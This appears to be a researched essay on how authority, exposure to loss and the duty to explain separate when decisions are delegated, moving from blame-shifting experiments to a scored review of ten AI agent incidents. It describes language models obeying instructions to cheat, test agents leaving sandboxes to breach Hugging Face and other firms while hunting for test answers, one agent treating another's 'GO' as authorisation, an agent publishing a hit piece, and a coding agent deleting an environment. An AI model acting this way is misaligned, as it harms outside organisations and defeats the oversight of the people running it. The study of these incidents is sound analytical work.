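Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on whether people act differently when different parties make a decision, bear its consequences and have to explain it. They often move one of these roles from one person to another and observe how both behave. Most participants were students or online volunteers playing for small sums, and only the newest experiments involve AI.

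### Letting someone else make the selfish choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth three Swiss francs apiece. One player, A, could split the points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and a second player, B, and one each for the two receivers. In some groups, A could also leave the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time.

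| How the unfair split came about | Points receivers took from A | Points receivers took from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A could always have guaranteed a fair split, but lost less than a third as many points when B made the unfair choice. Authority moved to B and most of the exposure went with it, while A still earned the nine points. Four in ten of the B players who got the choice were unfair, so an A who delegated could expect

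0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.

Choosing the fair split earned A an average of 4.80 points, and choosing the unfair one earned 4.73. The A players seem to have responded to the threat of punishment, since 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them and 56 per cent did when the receivers could. Over ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and the receivers did not punish A more over time.

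When the receivers could punish, the unfair split was the outcome in 38 per cent of the 32 groups where A had to decide alone and 39 per cent of the 36 groups where A could delegate. The samples are small, but they suggest that delegation changed who took the blame but not how often the receivers lost out.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Hiring may explain the difference from Zurich, where A had to accept whichever B the computer assigned. A principal who hires repeatedly can keep the stingiest agent without asking anyone to be stingy. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the psychology as a diffusion of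 responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, found the opposite pattern when principals could choose whether to delegate. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the delegates did. People who want most of the money may prefer to take it themselves, so an experiment that lets participants choose partly measures who delegates.

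A firm that buys an AI agent more closely resembles the principals who hired agents. It can compare several debt-collection agents and keep the one that brings in the most money, without ever asking how that agent talks to debtors. But software can't be penalized by losing points, so the firm can shift the risk of a penalty only to another party, such as the vendor or the employee who supervises the agent.

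That employee may attract blame even if she had no good option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an experiment in which intermediaries chose between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished the intermediary more, and the delegator less, than when the delegator chose an unfair outcome directly. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw, so making a choice, even a pointless one, was enough to draw punishment. A clerk whose screen offers her two bad ways to handle a customer's complaint is in a similar position.

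Moving only the explanation had a different effect. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced the decision. When a spokesperson announced an unfair split and there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A company that has a chatbot announce its refusals also separates the announcement from the decision, but customers cannot punish a chatbot and may react to it differently than to a person.

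### Is an AI agent more like a person or a die?

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a way to calculate responsibility. They give each player a share of blame according to how much that player's move raised the probability of the bad result. Let *p* be the probability of the unfair split before anyone has moved, and *q* the probability once A has delegated. If B then chooses the unfair split, the probability becomes 1, and the shares are

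A: (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), B: (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

Based on the players' choices, *p* was 0.39 and *q* was 0.40. A's share is then about 2 per cent, because delegating hardly changed the odds. But a quarter of the points that receivers took from the two players came from A. The receivers may have had different beliefs about the odds, or resented that A had passed up a guaranteed fair split. Even so, the measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

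Under this scheme, chance gets no blame, so if A raises the probability of an unfair result by leaving the choice to a die, A is fully responsible for that result. This matters for a shop that deploys a refund agent which rarely fails. If the agent does fail one weekend, the shop gets all the blame from people who think of the agent as a die, but almost none from people who think of it as another player, since deploying it barely raised the risk.

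Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, collected evidence on which view people take. They asked British and American volunteers to read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts to make money, and to rate the user and the AI from 0 to 100. Fifty people read a first version, in which the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. About 160 others each read one of three versions:

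| Who chose what | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points once the AI chose the method. Some of that drop is fair, because a user who asks for money hasn't necessarily asked the AI to steal it. But blame barely fell further when the user had not set the goal either, so readers seem to have held the user half responsible just for being involved with the system. Readers gave the AI 73 points of blame, so they treated it much more like a player than a die.

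Participants still judged the AI somewhat differently from a person in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and a person did the hacking, participants rated the person as more of a cause than they had rated an AI that did the same thing. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed. People blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed AI and people about equally in healthcare, and in a farming story blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision.

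In these stories, authority over the method moved from the user to the software, and so did the blame, although the software has nothing to lose. Defendants in California are not allowed to blame the machine, but a juror or an angry customer still can. The participants were only filling in a rating scale, and nobody has shown that people who have lost money would be as lenient toward a company.

### Asking a machine to cheat

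A person who delegates can also influence how the work gets done, more or less openly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues varied how explicit people had to be. In the first experiment, 597 Americans each watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

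| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people made delegation voluntary. About half delegated, whichever method they had, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

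Participants kept full authority over the program and all the profit whichever method they used, but the methods differed in what they would have had to admit. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has described a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can say, even to herself, that she only set a goal. Nobody asked participants for an explanation or threatened to punish them, so the effect cannot have come from fear of being caught. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating morally easier, partly by reducing the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest.

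The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have appeared honest 14 per cent of the time, close to the actual result. The pattern also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories, but random settings would have raised those numbers too. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95 to 75 per cent, which is harder to attribute to random choice because writing a dishonest rule takes deliberate effort.

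Most companies instruct their agents in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues tested this kind of instruction with another 390 people. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machine agents to cheat more than they asked human agents to. A further experiment replaced the die with a tax return, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Participants wanted their machine agents to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than their human agents (85.0 per cent).

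The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the time across the two tasks, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed about 60 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding a general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to reduce dishonesty in most of the models. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message. Newer models have replaced these four, and the rates may be different today.

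A clerk who can refuse to prepare a false tax return has a little authority over her employer's plan, and a reason to use it, because her own name would be on the return. When a firm replaces her with software that obeys, it loses that check, and the loss will not appear on an organisation chart. The loss matters most where managers set agents a target such as "recover 10 per cent more from late payers" and leave the method open. Such an instruction could make a manager more willing to benefit from misconduct, and Carro and Lagnado's ratings suggest that others would then blame the manager less for it. But an instruction to software usually leaves a record, unlike a hint to a colleague in a corridor.

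### Justifying a method or answering for a result

None of the people in the die-roll experiments expected to have to defend what they did. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how that expectation affects judgement, including when it weakens people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes the biases worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more self-critically if they expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience believes, and are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

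Each condition rules out an easier way to respond to having to explain a decision. Someone who knows what her boss thinks can agree with him, and someone who has already decided can spend her effort on excuses. If a manager has to explain the refund agent's payment limit to a colleague before she sets it, and she cannot guess the colleague's views, she has to look for weaknesses in her own plan. If the same colleague questions her only after the 40,000-euro weekend, she will probably defend what she did.

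Researchers also compare process accountability, which strengthens the duty to explain by making people justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, which increases exposure by judging people only on how the decision turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. In one experiment, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), process accountability led to better-calibrated probability judgements. A person is well calibrated if, for example, the events she rates as 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In other experiments, people who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project.

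One common explanation is that judging people on results may raise their stress so much that their thinking becomes rigid. Another is that people judged on results have to be right but aren't told how, whereas people who must justify their method know they are safe if the method is sound.

Process accountability does not always have an advantage. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three experiments in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability consistently did better when each clue counted separately, but the advantage did not carry over to harder tasks in which the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Another paper states its finding in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

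In the paper *Do the Right Thing*, managers gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, saw research data and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to be held accountable for their predictions. The paper concludes that accountability can make it harder for a diverse group to agree and may not improve its decisions.

Patil and colleagues see two reasons to doubt that the laboratory results carry over to firms. First, participants usually did not know what the experimenter considered a good method, so they had to think for themselves. Employees generally do know, because their firm has procedures, and their safest way to justify a decision is to show that they followed those procedures, even poor ones. Second, people in the process groups often expected an interview, which may have made them feel respected. Those in the outcome groups often got only a bonus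 for good results. Even changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" turns a request into an order, so some of the benefit could come from feeling respected.

If a firm gives its managers a checklist for approving an AI agent, they know the right answers in advance and can tick them off without thinking about what could go wrong. Judging managers on results also has a weakness when losses are rare. If 100 managers ran agents as risky as the bookkeeping firm's unchecked one, 98 would have no losses in an average year, and their employers could not tell them from careful managers.

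### Many hands

Two or three people share a decision in these experiments, but hundreds may contribute to one in a large organisation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson examined this problem of many hands in government and rejected two common solutions. One is to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or may accept full responsibility to end the questions. The other is to blame the whole organisation, which treats an official who objected the same as one who caused the harm. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, which requires someone to reconstruct and explain who did what.

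The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. She identified four barriers to accountability, and all four have appeared in the disputes over AI agents.

- **Many hands.** Teams and companies build a system together, and nobody controls or understands all of it. At PocketOS, the coding agent, the token and the instant deletion came from different companies.
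- **Bugs.** Programmers accept that all large programs contain errors. A failure then seems like bad weather, and nobody asks who should have caught it.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine because it is the nearest cause and cannot object, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.
- **Ownership without liability.** Producers claim full property rights in their software while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does. AI companies that sell their models "as is" do the same.

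The first barrier spreads authority across many people. Bugs and scapegoating weaken explanation, because people stop asking once they hear "it was a bug" or "it was the computer". The last barrier frees the producer from liability.

Nissenbaum argued that accountability should be kept separate from the duty to compensate. Compensation is based on what the victim needs, and an insurer can pay it without anyone having to answer for what happened. She still wanted producers of consumer software to be strictly liable for defects, so that they would have a reason to prevent them. She also called for clear standards of care, which would show when a programmer had fallen short. She relied on cases and argument and did not measure how often each barrier to accountability occurs.

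### The person nearest the machine

Even when responsibility is spread out, one person can end up with the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines operators who were blamed for systems they had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas an operator acting as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

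Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as intended and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

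Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found deep problems in how the plant was run, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points to other people who shaped the outcome. Designers had given the operators misleading instruments, managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and regulators had paid little attention to valve maintenance.

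The operators could switch off the pumps, so they had formal authority, but they lacked the information that would have given them real authority. A reviewer who must approve 200 of an AI agent's actions a day is in a similar position, and the record will show that she clicked "yes". But Elish chose her accidents because they illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame for others. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, which Porter and colleagues use as their example, was still recent when Elish was writing, and its outcome is a better test.

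### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which made her path harder to predict.

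The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. When the pause ended, it was too late to avoid the collision, and Uber had not allowed the software to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

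That one person was Rafaela Vasquez, who told investigators that she had been looking at the car's control screen. Hulu's records showed that her phone had been playing a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road, and it named her failure to watch it as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages as contributing causes. Uber had video of its drivers at work but rarely reviewed it. The Board also criticised Arizona's lax supervision of testing and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

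Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. She had a brake, a steering wheel and several seconds to act, which gave her more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had, so the blame she received was not entirely misplaced. But Uber alone decided how the software responded to people in the road, how many operators sat in the car and whether anyone checked on them. Both had authority over what happened that night, but only Vasquez was criminally punished, while Uber paid money.

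A lack of explanation was not the reason, since the car had stored detailed data and a public agency with the power to demand it published a thorough account of Uber's failings. Prosecutors charged Vasquez the following year and still did not charge the company, which shows that a good explanation can identify who had authority without changing who bears the loss.

An employee who watches an AI agent make payments has a job much like Vasquez's, with long periods when nothing goes wrong and her attention drifts. She will usually have more than a few seconds to react, and a misdirected payment is far more likely to get her fired than charged with a crime. Her employer could fire her without changing the agent's limits. Uber eventually did change its test cars' setup, putting a second person back in them, leaving Volvo's emergency braking on and removing the one-second pause. Vasquez could not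 have made any of those changes from the driver's seat.

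## Which of the three goes missing most often in agent incidents?

After the Tempe crash, a public agency explained in detail what Uber had done wrong. Few people harmed by an AI agent get such a detailed explanation, and some never learn that an agent was involved. Others get a good explanation but still bear the loss. To compare how often each of the three goes missing, we scored ten incidents in which an AI agent acted through a tool or an account. The scores are our judgement, and someone who weighed the evidence differently could change several.

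### The scoring rule

The sample covers July 2025 to November 2026, though the latest of the ten incidents became public in August 2026. It draws on the AI Incident Database (which collects reports that people submit), the OECD's incident monitor, company reports and the press. Each element gets one score for the time of the harm and another for thirty days after it ended. If no source dates the harm, the thirty days run from the first public report.

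- Somebody has authority if they could have blocked or halted the agent with controls that already existed, whether or not they used them.
- Exposure follows the outsider who lost most. If no outsider lost much, it follows whoever put the agent to work.
- Somebody has explanation if the injured party could identify them, they had the records for a true account, and they owed or had promised one. After thirty days a promise is not enough, and they must have given at least an outline of what the agent did and reached.

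An element is held if the party that has it also has at least one of the other two. It is misplaced if that party has neither, and missing if nobody has it. A company that outsiders can name always has a reputation to lose, which is enough exposure for its authority to count as held. An element is scored as unclear if public accounts don't settle which of these applies.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

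In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and it had lowered their safeguards for the test. The models left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, to look for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

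People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other, neither of which they were supposed to do. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the messages. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

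On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and resumed the tests. The people leading the response did not know about the agents' message board or its significance, although their colleagues had seen it in use more than five weeks earlier.

Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion. They announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but states that they did not know which model the system used. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its network. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its responsibility the next day.

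OpenAI's accounts of how it found out differ. Its statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had made its discovery earlier. OpenAI's August post credits the company's investigation with making the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a less flattering account, which OpenAI gave in a talk at a security conference on 5 August. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was itself affected by the attack. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. The August post and the talk both give 20 July as the date of the connection, but in the talk the decisive fact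 came from Hugging Face. The talk is more specific, and nothing in the August post contradicts it.

OpenAI also described its missed chances in two ways on the same day. Constantin quotes the technical report as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post uses "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that OpenAI fell short, since the first means just that an earlier response was possible.

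For five days, Hugging Face owed its users an explanation that only OpenAI could have completed. It apologised to them for any disruption. From a log of more than 17,000 actions, its staff could reconstruct what had happened on their own servers, but they couldn't tell whose agents had done it or why. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning but did not run its monitors for such reasoning on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

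OpenAI learned a good deal about the agents' motives once it read the records. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

In another case from the records, an agent paused after noting that its task did not cover real outside companies. A second agent then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on, though no one at OpenAI had approved it. The laboratory agents that obeyed strangers had made the same mistake, but here the message came from another copy of the software.

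Hugging Face did most of the cleanup on its own systems. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, with staff working around the clock. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused much of the work of analysing the attack because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI contributed to the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the services' owners.

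A Reuters story in Claims Journal said the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta caused no reported damage, which is true only if damage excludes the cost of repair. According to Constantin, the agents in OpenAI's test ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had costs too, since the agents had also broken into its own research network and it delayed training runs to improve security, but unlike Hugging Face, it had decided to run the test.

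Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made two requests of OpenAI rather than sue. On 25 July, he wrote that he had met its executives and asked them to release the agents' traces for researchers to study, and to provide 100 million dollars' worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Two days later, OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The first request was for explanation. The second would have moved some of the cost to OpenAI, though the benefit would have gone to the community rather than the company that did the repairs.

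Some security researchers thought Delangue was overstating the agents' autonomy. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that they blamed people for setting up the test environment badly, which would weaken the case for an industry-wide response. The authority score is the same either way, because OpenAI could have halted the test.

OpenAI was already under pressure to explain itself by 24 July, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the attack and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. But by the thirty-day mark on 12 August, Hugging Face had published a 23-page timeline with OpenAI's help, and OpenAI had given its talk, so the later score for explanation is "held".

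OpenAI has since changed its rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had chosen not to pause it.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April.

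Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude could therefore reach real systems without breaking out of anything, and it mistook them for part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it got into a company's database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, software Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, and Claude obtained a security company's credentials.

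The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot show a trend.

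Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July and contacted the organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

The records existed throughout, but nobody read those of the April incidents for about three months. The organisations did not know about the intrusions, so they could not ask for an explanation. Under the scoring rule, explanation was missing both at the time of the harm and thirty days later. Authority was not missing, because both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connection or stopped the tests.

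Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That description fits the model that stopped better than it fits Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was still analysing the incidents on 31 August and planned to work with METR on an independent review.

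### Meta's unnamed victim

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (The Information) that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company during a test and, according to one source, changed the company's internal systems. Irregular had supplied this test environment too, and a set-up mistake had again left internet access open.

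*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident and promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the three companies took to notice what their models were doing. Irregular was more reassuring, reporting no escape from the test environment, no sophisticated attack and no open issues. But eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta had not named the company, identified the systems or disclosed whether data was exposed.

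On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for much of the missing information. She requested a timeline with exact times, including when Meta first detected the activity and when it told the affected company. She also asked for complete transcripts of the test runs and the names of those who may approve tests with reduced safeguards, and she set a deadline of 7 September. Her questions cover all three elements, but a letter from one senator does not oblige a company to reply.

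According to Meta, Irregular notified the affected company. Until then, the company had no obvious way of knowing whose model had entered its systems, so explanation counts as missing for that period. It is unclear whether the company later received a proper account.

### An agent with an unknown owner

In the laboratory cases, there was at least a company to question once the facts came out, but Scott Shambaugh had no one to question. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and in February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent searched his past contributions and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent then stayed active on the code-sharing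 site GitHub while nobody claimed responsibility.

In mid-February, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, he called it a social experiment, said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and apologised. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's analysis of what the operator told him. The operator had supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". He had switched between models from several providers, so no provider saw everything the agent did. He did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the post was published.

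The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of those lines had appeared, so even he could not fully explain why the agent behaved as it did.

Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did in public, so he could only estimate who was behind the attack. He gave a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had posed as an agent. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and posts that appeared too quickly for a human to have researched them. But he notes that the operator had reason to play down his own role and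 could have invented his whole account.

Authority was misplaced with the operator. He could have stopped the agent at any time, but he had almost nothing to lose because he was anonymous and had kept his personal data off the machine it ran on. The reputational damage fell on Shambaugh, who could neither stop the agent nor explain it. The operator's statement doesn't count as explanation under the rule, since nobody can question an anonymous person or hold him to his answer. This is the only one of the ten incidents in which all three elements failed and stayed that way for a month.

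### Amazon's argument about the cause

Amazon knew who had run its agent and could establish what the agent had done, but its explanation was publicly disputed. In mid-December 2025, one of its cloud services had a 13-hour interruption. In February, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without human intervention. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

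Amazon published an unusually sharp rebuttal, which GeekWire compares with the newspaper's story. It blamed user error, saying that somebody had given a role broader access than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon had received no customer enquiries about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second incident false. A spokesperson later clarified that the second incident had happened in a part of Amazon outside the cloud business.

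The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, since the agent may have chosen to delete the environment and the access settings may have allowed it to. Both would then be causes in Porter and colleagues' sense, and the dispute is about which one to call the cause. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. "User error" also leaves out what managers had asked of the users. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80 per cent weekly use of AI tools and was tracking it closely.

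After the outage, Amazon began requiring a second engineer's review for access to live systems. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon had authority over the agent, did the repairs, and had an internal report on the cause before the press knew of the outage. All three elements therefore count as held, which shows that the scores are poor evidence of whether anyone behaved well.

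### The scores

The evidence for three further incidents comes from brief reports. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI paused a model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub. OpenAI described the incident on 20 July 2026. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* covers an agent that wrote angry blog posts after Wikipedia's volunteer editors caught and banned it.

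The Replit and PocketOS deletions complete the ten. A single entry in the table means that the score was the same on both dates.

| Incident | Authority | Exposure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Missing, then held | Misplaced, then held | Held |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Held | Held | Held |
| matplotlib, February 2026 | Misplaced | Misplaced | Missing |
| Wikipedia, 2026 | Held | Held | Unclear |
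| PocketOS, April 2026 | Held | Misplaced | Held |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Held | Misplaced | Missing |
| OpenAI's GitHub post, public in July 2026 | Held | Unclear | Unclear, then held |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Held | Misplaced | Missing, then held |
| Meta's test, public in August 2026 | Held | Misplaced | Missing, then unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, public in August 2026 | Held | Unclear | Unclear, then held |

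Authority was missing only in the Replit case. Jason Lemkin had ordered a freeze, but nothing enforced it, and no control kept the agent away from his live data until Replit separated the databases. PocketOS could have limited its agent with narrower access tokens, though it did not realise this. In that case, the exposure fell on the car rental firms, which had no say over the agent and no record of their customers' bookings.

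At the time of the harm, explanation was missing in four incidents, authority in one and exposure in none. Explanation also had the most unclear scores, three out of ten.

### Does the ranking hold?

Explanation is still missing most often if only the later date counts, but its lead shrinks to two incidents against none for authority or cost. If Anthropic's thirty days ran from the discovery in July instead of the harm in April, its explanation would count as held, and the matplotlib case would be the only one missing an explanation.

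Explanation no longer goes missing most often if the five laboratory tests are excluded. Among the five agents in ordinary use, explanation and authority were each missing once at the time of the harm. People who use a commercial agent for their own business usually know which agent was involved and whom to ask, while the victims of the laboratory tests had no relationship with the companies whose models broke in.

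If misplaced elements count as missing, exposure is missing most often. At the time of the harm, it is missing in six incidents, explanation in four and authority in two. A month later, the figures are five, two and one. If the laboratory tests are also left out, exposure is still missing most often at the time of the harm, in three incidents, followed by authority in two and explanation in one.

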